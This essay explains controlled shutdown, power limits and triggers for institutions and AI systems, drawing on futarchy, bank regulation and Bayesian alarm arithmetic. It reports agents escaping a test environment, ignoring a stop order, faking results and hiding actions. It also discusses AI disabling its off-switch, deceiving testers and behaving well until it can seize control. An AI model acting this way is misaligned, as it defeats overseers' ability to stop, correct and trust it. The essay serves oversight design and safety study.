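# Controlled shutdown and governance triggers for institutions and AI systems that exceed their mandate

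## What a controlled shutdown is and what it is meant to prevent

A controlled shutdown is a planned procedure for stopping a system that leaves it and the people who depend on it in a safe state, where the stopped system does no further harm. Chemical plants and railways have long had such procedures. Lawyers, engineers and writers on governance now apply the idea to organisations that pursue a goal single-mindedly and to artificial intelligence (AI).

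Institutions and AI systems both start with a mandate, meaning the purposes, powers and resources that someone has given them. A health charity may have a fixed grant to vaccinate children in one province, and a software agent may have access to one mailbox so that it can tidy it. Extra money, influence or control would usually help with the task, so either may gather more than anyone intended. A system has gone rogue when it acts outside its mandate in a way that those in charge did not authorise and would not accept, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A controlled shutdown is a safeguard against that, and against the slower case in which an institution or AI system grows too strong to stop before anyone has caught it breaking a rule.

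The problem is most acute in optimising institutions, which make decisions to raise a stated measure of success as far as possible. A company run strictly for its share price comes close to this. So would a government under futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using betting markets on which policy will best raise an agreed measure.

### Why more power helps with almost any goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer repeats an example from Stuart Russell about a machine that fetches coffee. If someone switches the machine off halfway, there will be no coffee. A machine intelligent enough to work this out therefore has a reason to disable its off-switch, even though nobody gave it any wish to survive. The same argument applies to a machine whose goal is to cure cancer or compute digits of pi. Acquiring money is likewise a good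 first step towards most goals. This pattern, in which very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, is called instrumental convergence. The disposition to accept correction or shutdown, rather than work against it, is called corrigibility.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and they measure the power of a situation by averaging how well an agent could do from there across many possible goals. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads only to being switched off, and the other opens onto a corridor that leads to any of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent's goal ranks highest, the agent has a three in four chance of choosing the corridor. Turner and colleagues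 prove more generally that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for randomly drawn goals tend to move towards situations that keep more options open. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports later extensions of this result to some strategies that are not optimal and to agents that learn their own goals.

How much this proves is disputed. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines both the informal argument and the theorems, and concludes that neither establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. A tendency across random goals does not tell us which goals a trained system will have, or how far it would go in pursuing them. But the case for a shutdown procedure needs only the weaker claim that some capable systems will sometimes do better at their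 task by keeping access they should have given up, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that penalising visible power-seeking may teach an AI system to seek power discreetly or where monitoring is thin. This is because gaining power often produces useful results, which trainers reward. Penalties might have the same effect on a regulated company.

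### Organisations, and where the comparison breaks down

An organisation's members can produce much the same result as in Russell's argument, even though no single mind reasons it through. Staff lose their jobs if the organisation closes, which gives them a reason to find new work for it when the old work is done. A larger budget helps with nearly any programme a manager has in mind, and managers seldom have a reason to ask for a smaller one. The organisation can also win over the people whose job is to restrain it, which is known as capture.

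The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, borrows the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" and explains how pay can capture the people meant to steer them. Companies reward executives and board members with stock options, so these people profit from a higher share price, which is also what the company exists to pursue. His strongest example is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, which successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors. The company eventually faced consequences, after most of the damage was done. O'Reilly picks his examples from firms that did harm, so they show how capture can work but not how common it is.

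The comparison with AI is useful up to a point, and then three differences start to matter.

One difficulty in stopping an AI agent is its speed. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, which is fast for a public agency. But in *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes a trading agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling an agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on software that makes decisions people cannot interpret and operates at unprecedented speed and scale.

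AI models are also easier to copy than institutions. A charity that wants a second branch has to hire people and rent rooms, which leaves traces. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can duplicate quickly. Perez notes that an outsider cannot readily confirm that a model is gone. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures, the agency had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had done so.

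I think the most important difference between institutions and AI systems is that institutions act through people, who can refuse.

US law protects workers who refuse a task that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but the protection is far from complete. Volkswagen's managers and engineers went ahead with a scheme to program its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Still, those people could object or inform on the company, and two of them went to prison, while the cars did nothing to resist. Perez argues that the law of stopping has always assumed this division between scheming humans and inert machines, and that a capable AI agent breaks it.

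An AI system is easier to shut down than an institution in one respect. The model only outputs requests, and an ordinary program that holds the passwords carries them out. That program will not refuse the model's orders on grounds of conscience, as a human official might, but whoever controls it can revoke a password or cut a connection regardless of what the model outputs.

### Kill switches, pauses, shutdowns and supervised reform

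People use "shutdown" loosely for several different interventions. One is the kill switch, an emergency means of stopping a system quickly, often by a single order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, is named after it. The red button beside an escalator is an everyday example, and it works because an escalator is usually safe once it stops.

Many systems are dangerous to stop abruptly. A running chemical process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and a sudden halt can release all of them at once. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order, which is the standard example of a controlled shutdown. Machinery standards also distinguish a stop that cuts power immediately from one that brings the machine to a halt before cutting power. An institution that pays pensions or runs a hospital is similar to the chemical plant, because stopping it abruptly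 could harm the people who depend on it.

A pause stops an activity but leaves open the possibility of resuming it. The order that grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, and set no date for the fleet's return. The aircraft flew again only after a software change, new training and recertification.

Under supervised reform, the system keeps running on conditions that an outside body enforces. Courts often deal with powerful companies this way, but the weakness is that the company itself carries out the order. When a US court ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and showed users a warning screen first. The court held Apple in contempt. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a company can be held in contempt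 for breaching the "spirit" of such an order.

In a graded response, these interventions escalate from closer inspection through restriction and pause to permanent closure. The milder steps do less harm if the alarm turns out to be false, but they also give a system that is gathering power more time to do so.

### The parts of the safeguard

The safeguard needs the same parts at every rung. It needs a limit, so that everyone knows how much power is too much, and a trigger, which is a condition set in advance that requires or permits an intervention. A person or body, called the halting authority, must have the right to order the stop and the means to carry it out. The plan must describe the safe state that the stop should reach. Afterwards, someone must review the decision and decide whether the system may run again.

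Perez divides the problem into four dimensions. Technical affordances are what can physically be stopped, at which point, how fast and with what side effects. Interruption authority is who may stop what, under which conditions and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies acting. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, check or contest a stop. For an escalator, what a passer-by can see is enough, but a chemical plant requires certified operators and instrument readings.

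| Part of the safeguard | What it settles | Nearest dimension in Perez |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | How much power is too much | None; he begins with a hazard |
| Trigger | What evidence is enough, and whose | Epistemic triggers and epistemic standing |
| Halting authority | Who may order the stop | Interruption authority |
| Means | What they can actually stop, and how fast | Technical affordances |
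| Safe state | What condition the stop must leave behind | Technical affordances, for harm done by the stop itself |
| Review | Who may contest the stop or allow a restart | Interruption authority and epistemic standing |

The missing entry in the first row reflects a difference in subject. Perez is concerned with machines that cause harm, and a fire or a crash doesn't have to be defined in advance. An institution that has grown too powerful may not have harmed anyone yet, so without a written limit a trigger has nothing to detect.

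His framework still fits disputes over AI well. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The withdrawal worked without difficulty, but there was a dispute over who should have the power to order a stop, on what evidence, and whose judgement of the models' safety should prevail.

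### How one missing part defeats the rest

When one part of a controlled shutdown fails, the other parts help little, as accidents with ordinary machines show. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high pressure in the equipment set off alarms, so the trigger worked. But the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensed water, and nobody with the authority to act understood that the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

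People may fail to use a stop control even when anyone is allowed to use it. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator, with the same button, trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. According to Conitzer, people may be tempted to keep an AI system running because they are benefiting from it, a motive the riders did not have.

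Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, typed an order to stop to an AI agent that was deleting her email, but the agent carried on. It had deleted hundreds of messages by the time she reached her computer and killed the process by hand (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). The incident is minor and known here from a secondary account, but it shows that someone can have the authority to stop a system and still lack an immediate means of doing so.

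Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop of any kind in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but absent, with 506 lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 lacking the technology. For agents that act with little supervision, most gaps were technical (30 of 35). Two language models did the first round of coding, and the overall split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The result for agents rests on few cases, but it is a reason not to assume that a new law would be enough.

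A shutdown can also succeed and still kill people if nobody makes sure that the system will stay safe afterwards. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it without its air brakes. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off the engine, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people.

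The last step is review, and skipping it can undo the earlier steps. Conitzer imagines an AI system that shuts itself down when it reaches a dangerous level of capability, as its designers intended. He observes that the failsafe was pointless if the designers simply switch the system back on and make the next shutdown harder to trigger.

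## Setting the mandate and a limit on power

A limit on power is useful only if someone can check whether the institution or AI system has stayed within it. "The foundation must not become too influential" is too vague to check, because its trustees and critics could read the same accounts and disagree about whether it had broken the limit. "The foundation's assets must not exceed 1% of national wealth" is better, but the drafter still has to specify which statistic counts as national wealth, which date applies, and who does the measuring. The drafter should also state what happens when the foundation exceeds the limit and who may change the figure.

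A mandate should be specific enough for an outsider to check whether it has been fulfilled. An outsider can confirm that a charity has vaccinated the children of one province, but "improve public health" has no end point, so it can be used to justify any budget. A software agent's mandate can list the accounts it may use, the amount it may spend and the number of copies that may run at once. The program that carries out the agent's requests can enforce much of that list by refusing anything outside it, whereas a foundation's charter depends on people to enforce it.

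A precise goal does not by itself limit an institution's power, and it may even give the institution a better reason to grow. Futarchy is a good case to study because its design rests on an explicit measure of success and Hanson has written about how it might come to resist control.

### How futarchy works

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposes splitting government into two jobs. Voters say what they want, and their elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare after the fact. Speculators bet on which policies will raise that welfare. The measure might combine economic output with figures for health, leisure, inequality and the environment.

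Suppose someone proposes a new tax. Two betting markets open on what the welfare score will be in ten years. Bets in one count only if the government adopts the tax, and bets in the other only if it doesn't. If traders put the score at 62 with the tax and 60 without it, the tax becomes law, and the bets that assumed its rejection are void. Ten years later, the official score settles the remaining bets. Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that such markets gather information well because people who know little either stay out or lose money and stop betting.

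Both the mandate and the limit depend on a good measure. Hanson insists on a single number. *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* appeals to standard decision theory, on which a government can act consistently only if it combines all its values into one scale. Lizka V (2021), in *Issues with futarchy*, doubts that anyone can build a number that is both hard to manipulate and close to what people care about. A survey of happiness captures something important, but a firm with a stake in the result could bribe the pollsters. Economic output is harder to fake, but if it counted every payment, a law making people hand each other $100 bills for an hour a day would raise it. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The law also applies to a measure of power in a written limit, since the institution under the limit has a reason to make the figure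 look small.

### Why a futarchy would grow and defend its goal

Large organisations are hard to run well, which keeps many from growing further. In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson reasons that better decisions would weaken this limit. He expects larger organisations, governments and charities that take on more of social life, and perhaps bigger national alliances or a world government. A reader of the post suggested that large organisations would also grow because bets on large decisions would attract more trading, giving these organisations better advice than small ones and leading people to hand them more decisions.

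Hanson sees dangers in this growth. He thinks even the United States has too much government today, and in *Dangers of Competent Governance* he admits that his own invention would bring much more of it if it worked as he hopes, and that most societies might use the invention to pursue the wrong goals. Weak government has left room for competition between different ways of living. A strong government with a bad goal could go wrong faster, with less competition to correct it. These are forecasts, and Hanson says the system is only now getting substantial trials.

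Hanson's argument about self-protection concerns futarchies whose measure includes the distant future, a kind of measure he favours. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* he suggests that a large polity put perhaps 30% of the weight on a "sacred" goal, such as the date when a million people live in space, and the rest on ordinary things like peace and income.

Suppose that voters lose interest in space and someone proposes dropping the goal. If the markets decide, traders must estimate how the change would affect the *current* measure, which still includes the space goal. A government that stops working towards space settlement will probably achieve it later or never, so the estimate falls and the proposal fails. This happens even if no trader cares about space or about keeping futarchy. In *Futarchy And Self-Dealing Governance*, Hanson concludes that a futarchy with a long-term measure would resist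 changes to that measure. It would also resist a switch to another form of government that looked less effective at achieving the current goals or likely to pursue different ones. A futarchy with a short-term measure would have much less reason to resist, because a change of goal has little time to affect the score.

The same post says a futarchy would try to undermine constitutional limits more consistently than any other part of the system. Such limits can help a government keep promises it will later be tempted to break. Apart from that, a trader estimating the score would see a limit only as removing options that might raise it.

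Hanson is more optimistic in *A Virtuous Governance Cycle*, which argues that a futarchy would readily replace itself with a better system, provided the new system preserved the outcome measurements, the assets people bet with and the way bets pay out. The futarchy could use its markets to evaluate that change like any other. The two posts are compatible, because a futarchy might easily give up its methods while holding on to its goal, which is what an outside overseer would most need to be able to change.

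Real traders may well behave differently because, as Lizka V points out, patient bettors are rare. Someone who thinks a market is mispriced by 10% will correct it if the bet pays out in a year. If the bet pays out in twenty, the same correction earns about half a percent a year, and the money is better invested elsewhere. A futarchy with a goal centuries away might therefore defend that goal weakly, because few people would bother to price the damage. This weakens Hanson's prediction but should not reassure an overseer much, since the same shortage of patient traders would let harmful long-term policies through.

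Hanson's main safeguard is a separate system, outside the markets' control, that would choose the welfare measure, the trading rules, the procedure for making proposals and the constitutional limits. He concedes that permitted policies might still influence that system through channels that are hard to see and block. For example, a market-approved budget could leave it with too few staff. Lizka V suggests that courts could rule on whether a group is manipulating the welfare measure and impose harsh penalties, though she expects this to be very hard. Neither proposes a board with the power to reform or end a futarchy. Hanson's separate system comes closest because it could rewrite the measure, but he does not give it the power to close the markets or say who would staff it.

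Lizka V also argues that an experiment, such as trying a risky institution, can be worth running even if it is as likely to harm as to help, provided the people running it will learn from it and keep their influence over whether it continues. She warns that some experiments may become hard to stop once they begin. A limit on power is one way to keep meeting her condition as the institution grows.

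### How AI could make a goal permanent

Human institutions seldom keep their original goals for centuries, because leaders die, subordinates rebel and foreign armies invade. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these sources of change. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

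An institution with such AI could record its founders' values in far more detail than a written charter allows. It could keep AI minds that had studied those values and could judge new cases. It could also store copies in many places and use error-correcting codes to repair damaged data. AI systems could do all of its work. To stop their values from drifting, the institution could start a fresh copy of an original system for each hard decision, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different histories. Forethought concludes that such an institution could pursue almost any goal until something outside stopped it or the goal itself required it to stop.

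The best-known part of the claim, that an institution could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years, requires stronger conditions. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. It could then build loyal AI systems in numbers no rival could match and monitor everyone else closely enough to prevent a challenge.

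Forethought presents all this as feasible, not as likely. It considers the arguments about storing values and fending off attack solid. It is less sure that anyone could give AI systems the intended values and keep those values from drifting, and it says nobody yet knows how to give AI systems the intended values. It leaves open how many people would choose to build such an institution. Perhaps almost nobody would want one whose goal they could not later change, but Forethought also gives reasons why some groups would seek lasting stability.

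Two smaller points in the argument matter more for drafting a limit than its claim about millions of years. First, many coups succeed because soldiers or officials join in or stand aside. An institution that ran on AI would have removed the people who could refuse its orders, so it would be harder to restrain than an ordinary institution. Second, an institution could become stable gradually, by securing itself for a few decades and using that time to secure itself for longer, so there might never be a clear moment when its goals became fixed. A drafter therefore has to set the limit well below the point at which the institution might become unstoppable, because nobody will be able to identify that point as it passes.

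Forethought also suggests that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. A mandate can list those sources, and the halting authority should be one of them.

### Ways to measure power

The AI literature offers a formal definition of power. Turner and colleagues, whose result about power-seeking came up earlier, define the power of a situation *s* as

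POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R is a goal drawn at random, and R(*s*) is the reward it assigns to the current situation, *s*. V\*(*s*) is the total reward the best possible strategy would collect from then on, counting later rewards for less. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E means the average over all the goals that might be drawn, and the fraction at the front converts the total to an average reward per step.

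In the earlier example, an agent chose between being switched off and entering a corridor that led to three other outcomes. Suppose each final outcome has a fixed value, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the agent receives at every step. A switched-off agent gets only one draw, so its power is 0.5. An agent in the corridor can choose the best of three draws, which averages 0.75.

No inspector could calculate this for a real foundation. The definition requires a full list of situations and actions and a probability for every goal, and it assumes the agent always finds the best strategy. It also treats other people as part of the surroundings, so it does not show whether the agent gained its options at their expense. An official who can sign cheques has the same score whether the law granted that power or the official stole it. Even the switched-off agent scores 0.5 rather than zero, so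 the number is informative only in comparisons.

Drafters have to fall back on cruder measures that an auditor can observe.

| Measure | In an institution | In an AI system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resources | Assets as a share of national wealth | Money, accounts and computing power it can use | Misses influence that is not an asset |
| Control over its own rules and overseers | Seats it fills and regulators' budgets it pays | Ability to change its own permissions, tests or activity records | Misses informal pressure |
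| Others' dependence on it | Clients with no other supplier or funder | Services that would fail without it | Rises with honest success too |
| Cost of removing it | Time, money and votes needed to close it | Time needed to cut it off and move its work elsewhere | Hard to know without a trial |

Share of resources is the easiest of these to audit and also the easiest to evade. Control over rules and overseers more directly makes an institution hard to stop, and a drafter can often ban it outright instead of setting a percentage limit. For example, a mandate can bar a company from choosing its own inspector and an AI agent from editing the records of its own activity, since neither needs that power.

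Dependence is harder to judge. A water company can have millions of customers with no other supplier and have done nothing wrong. High dependence calls for a plan to keep the water running, but it is weak evidence of a grab for power. The difficulty of removal most directly affects whether a shutdown would work, but it can grow unnoticed for years, and people usually discover it only when they attempt a removal.

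Hanson's signs of a self-dealing government are bigger budgets, larger shares for its allies and growing difficulty in removing it. These signs cover three rows of the table. Larger shares for allies are easy to overlook because an institution's allies do not appear in its accounts.

### The Thellusson will

English law has dealt before with a fortune designed to grow for generations. Peter Thellusson, a merchant who died in 1797, left land worth about £5,000 a year and more than £600,000 in other property. His will told the trustees to keep reinvesting the income until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild alive at his death had died. Certain descendants would then divide the total, which one estimate put at over £14 million.

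The family challenged the will in court, but the judges upheld it, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. Parliament had already passed the Accumulations Act 1800 to prevent similar wills. The Act let a person who set up such an arrangement choose one of a few periods for reinvesting the income. These included the person's own lifetime, the twenty-one years after their death, and the childhood of certain beneficiaries. The Act's exceptions included the payment of debts and income from timber.

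Parliament limited the time but not the amount. A court could therefore check compliance with a calendar, and nobody had to value an estate or decide how much private wealth was dangerous. The rule's weakness was that it treated a small family trust the same way as one large enough to threaten the nation.

The fortune people had feared never appeared. A dispute over who the heirs were reached the House of Lords in 1859, and legal costs had used up so much of the estate that the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left. Although the case is a good model for drafting a limit, it is poor evidence that compounding wealth will take over an economy.

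The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* later abolished the restrictions on accumulation for most trusts in England and Wales from April 2010. The *Explanatory Notes* (2009) to the Act define accumulation as turning a trust's income into capital. Charitable trusts may still generally accumulate income for no more than twenty-one years from the first day on which the trustees could or had to do so. A founder may instead let the power run until his or her own death, and a court or the Charity Commission may provide for a longer period.

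When the accumulation period ends, the income goes wherever it would have gone if the trustees had no power to accumulate it. Nobody has to prove that the charity has become too rich, and the trustees cannot extend the period themselves. Both features are worth copying when limiting any institution that pursues a goal without an end date.

### The example fund

Some donors want funds that would conflict with this kind of rule. Founders Pledge (2020), whose members promise part of their wealth to charity, considered a fund that would invest its money by default, potentially for centuries or millennia, and make a grant only when there was a strong case that giving now was better than investing further. Palladium's *Permanent Games for Progress* proposes a lasting pool of capital tied to one civilisational goal, with rules for creating, transforming and destroying the organisations it funds.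 A limit on each organisation would not cover the pool itself.

A fund of this kind with a mandate to prevent pandemics might start with 0.1% of national wealth and grow 2% a year faster than the economy. After *t* years its share would be 0.1% × 1.02^*t*, or about 0.7% after 100 years, 5% after 200 and 38% after 300. If its charter capped its share at 1%, it would reach the cap after about 116 years.

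The later figures are unreliable because the fund would by then be a large part of the economy it is supposed to outgrow. The formula would give it more than all national wealth after about 349 years. If the fund instead grows 2% a year faster than everyone else's wealth, its share after 300 years is about 28%, but the date it reaches the 1% cap hardly changes. That date depends much more on the size of the growth advantage. With an advantage of 1% a year, the fund reaches the cap in about year 231, and with 3% it does so in year 78. The case of Thellusson's heirs shows that fees, lawsuits and bad management may eliminate the advantage altogether.

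A twenty-one-year rule would stop the fund from reinvesting when it held about 0.15% of national wealth, far below the 1% cap. But the rule covers only income, so the fund could still grow if the price of its shares rose.

The 1% cap has a larger gap, because it counts only assets and the trustees can convert assets into influence. Suppose they let the fund reach 0.9% of national wealth and then spend all of its extra growth, about 0.018% of national wealth a year. They pay for university posts, policy institutes, campaigns and well-paid jobs for officials who leave the agency that audits them. In fifty years they spend the equivalent of 0.9% of national wealth, as much as the fund holds, while the auditor reports the same 0.9% every year. Most of the spending might fall within the mandate, since a fund against pandemics has legitimate reasons to support public health research.

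The trustees could also get around the cap with a chain of companies. Suppose the fund owns 51% of one company, whose only asset is 51% of a second, whose only asset is 51% of a third. The fund controls the third company but owns only about 13% of its value (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). With holdings worth 1% of national wealth, it could control businesses worth about 7.5% without breaching the cap.

A better limit would count in full any company whose board the fund can choose, which would expose the chain. It would forbid the fund to pay, appoint or later employ anyone who audits it. It could also require the fund to name every organisation that gets more than, say, a quarter of its income from the fund, so that dependence is visible before a closure puts a hospital or laboratory at risk. These clauses would cover most of the schemes above, but not a minister who hopes for the fund's goodwill.

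The easiest way for the trustees to evade the cap is to change the definition of national wealth, which doesn't require any change to the fund's holdings. If they persuade the government to adopt a broader definition that doubles the total, the fund's share halves immediately, and the fund gains another thirty-five years before it reaches the cap. The charter should therefore fix the definition on the day the fund begins, and leave any later change to people whom the fund cannot pay or appoint.

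## Deciding when a system has gone rogue

A limit written into a charter has no effect until someone decides that the institution has crossed it. A trigger specifies in advance what evidence is enough for that decision. For the pandemic fund, the obvious trigger is an auditor's finding that its assets exceed 1% of national wealth. By then the trustees may have spent decades buying goodwill, so a drafter might prefer a trigger based on an earlier sign, such as several auditors leaving for jobs at the fund.

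Acting on early signs leaves time to respond. If the fund grows as in the earlier example, it reaches 0.5% of national wealth in year 81 and the 1% cap in year 116, so a trigger at 0.5% would give an overseer 35 years to inspect, warn and restrict. A fund of that size may have done nothing wrong, though, and its trustees will say so. Few people dispute a stop that follows proven harm, but by then it may come too late to prevent that harm.

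According to Perez, existing legal institutions can usually stop a system once its harm is visible, especially if the harm is public. They do much worse with small harms that add up unless someone intervenes early, and with catastrophes that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record. He also describes AI agents that drift, taking steps that each look sensible until they break a rule. In a study by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori, which he cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. This result is encouraging for early triggers, although a fast agent may take four steps in seconds, which leaves time for a program to respond but not a person.

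### How US bank regulators use fixed thresholds

A trigger can be a fixed number or an official's judgement. In the 1980s US supervisors used their judgement to keep many failing savings institutions open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which ties what regulators must do to how much capital a bank has. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and repaid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures their deposits.

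Regulators use several capital ratios, and a bank has to meet all of them to stay in a category. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's core capital with its total assets.

| Category | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
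| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and needs approval for acquisitions and new branches; the law restricts its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank raise capital or replace its managers; senior executives need approval for bonuses |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The regulator must generally put the bank into receivership or a similar process within 90 days |

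Regulators keep some discretion. They can treat a bank as though it were in a lower category when they find it in an unsafe condition, and they can delay receivership if they and the deposit insurer agree that something else would work better. But the law does not let them wait indefinitely without giving a reason.

The system's weakness is that a bank's capital falls only once the bank records a loss, which managers often have reasons to delay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed prompt corrective action in 2011 and found it had not prevented widespread losses. Bank failures since 2008 had cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Poor earnings, bad loans, a shortage of ready cash and heavy lending to one sector had been earlier warning signs than capital. The office recommended that regulators consider additional triggers tied to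 unsafe practices.

Silicon Valley Bank still met the standards for the top regulatory capital category in March 2023, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Regulators closed it the next morning. Its bonds had lost much of their market value, but the rules let the bank leave most of that loss out of its capital ratios.

A charter for the pandemic fund could copy the escalating duties without relying on a single figure. The 1% cap has the same fault as a capital ratio, because the trustees can stay under it while the danger grows. The charter could use the fixed number to set a minimum response and let the overseer do more when other signs are bad.

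### When good behaviour is poor evidence

Bank capital is a late signal even when nobody is hiding anything. A system that conceals its conduct is harder to catch. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, describes two versions of this problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*.

Karnofsky calls one difficulty with testing AI models the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used banned drugs throughout his career and hidden it with sophisticated methods. If developers catch an AI model deceiving them, change its training and then see fewer deceptions, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at calculating when it would be caught. The test results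 would look the same in all three cases. Karnofsky points out that a model that deceives only when it is unlikely to be caught could still be useful if audits were common enough. He also hopes researchers will learn to detect deception from a model's internal workings.

The King Lear problem would remain even if nobody lied during the test. Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him until they have it and then show their contempt. How someone behaves while you can punish them is weak evidence of how they will behave once you can't. An AI system with an ambitious aim might do best by behaving well in every test until it had a real chance to take control. Nobody can test this cleanly, because a realistic test would have to give the system the power in question. Trustees of a foundation could likewise behave well while someone could remove them.

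Karnofsky also worried that the AI systems of the time were too limited to show deception worth studying, but that has changed. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the incidents included faked results and attempts to hide what the agents had done.

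Perez adds that as systems become more capable, they may try to gain power only in ways that nobody would detect. A fall in incidents could then mean that the risk has become harder to see. But if both a bad record and a clean one count against a system, no evidence could ever clear it. Overseers can partly avoid this problem by using evidence that the system cannot influence. This might be records held by the companies a foundation deals with, or activity logs on a machine that an AI agent cannot reach.

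### What one alarm is worth

Even a fairly accurate test, honestly run, can mislead when breaches are rare. Suppose that in any given year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the trustees of the pandemic fund are secretly breaking their limit. An annual audit raises an alarm in 90% of years with a breach and in 2% of years without one. If this year's audit raises an alarm, the chance that the trustees are breaking their limit is still only about 4%.

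To see why, imagine 100,000 such years. The trustees break the limit in 100 of them, and the audit catches 90. They are innocent in the other 99,900, and the audit wrongly flags 1,998 of those. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are therefore real. In one line, using Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(breach | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

An inspector responsible for fifty such funds would get about one alarm a year, but a real one only about every twenty-two years on average. The inspector could easily start explaining alarms away, as the operators at La Porte did.

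A second alarm makes a real breach much more likely if it is independent of the first. Suppose another agency, with the same accuracy, works only from the records of the banks and companies that deal with the fund. It would flag 81 of the 90 real breaches and about 40 of the 1,998 false alarms, so if both agencies raise an alarm, the chance of a real breach rises to 81 in 121, or about 67%.

More indicators do not always make a better trigger, because the result depends on how the drafter combines them.

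| Trigger | Real breaches caught | Innocent years flagged | Chance that a flagged case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 2% | 4% |
| Either of two independent tests | 99% | About 4% | 2% |
| Both of two independent tests | 81% | 0.04% | 67% |

Requiring both alarms to go off before acting makes a false accusation much less likely but misses almost twice as many real breaches. Acting when either one goes off catches nearly all of them but doubles the number of years without a breach that someone has to investigate.

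The same arithmetic shows how much reassurance a clean audit provides. If audits catch 90% of breaches, a clean audit lowers the chance of a breach from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If the trustees have learned what the auditors look for and the true catch rate is only 10%, a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,100. The auditors might not know that the catch rate had fallen, since they would have measured it on trustees who got caught.

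The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is also a guess. If the true figure were 1 in 100, a single alarm would mean a 31% chance of a real breach.

### When an alarm justifies a stop

The probability alone doesn't settle what an overseer should do, because a needless stop and a missed breach may have very different costs. Let *p* be the chance that the breach is real, C the cost of a needless stop, and H the harm that a stop averts if the breach is real, after subtracting the cost of the stop itself. An overseer who stops the fund has a chance of 1 − *p* of losing C for nothing. One who lets it continue has a chance *p* of suffering H. Stopping is better on average when

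*p* × H > (1 − *p*) × C, which rearranges to *p* > C / (C + H)

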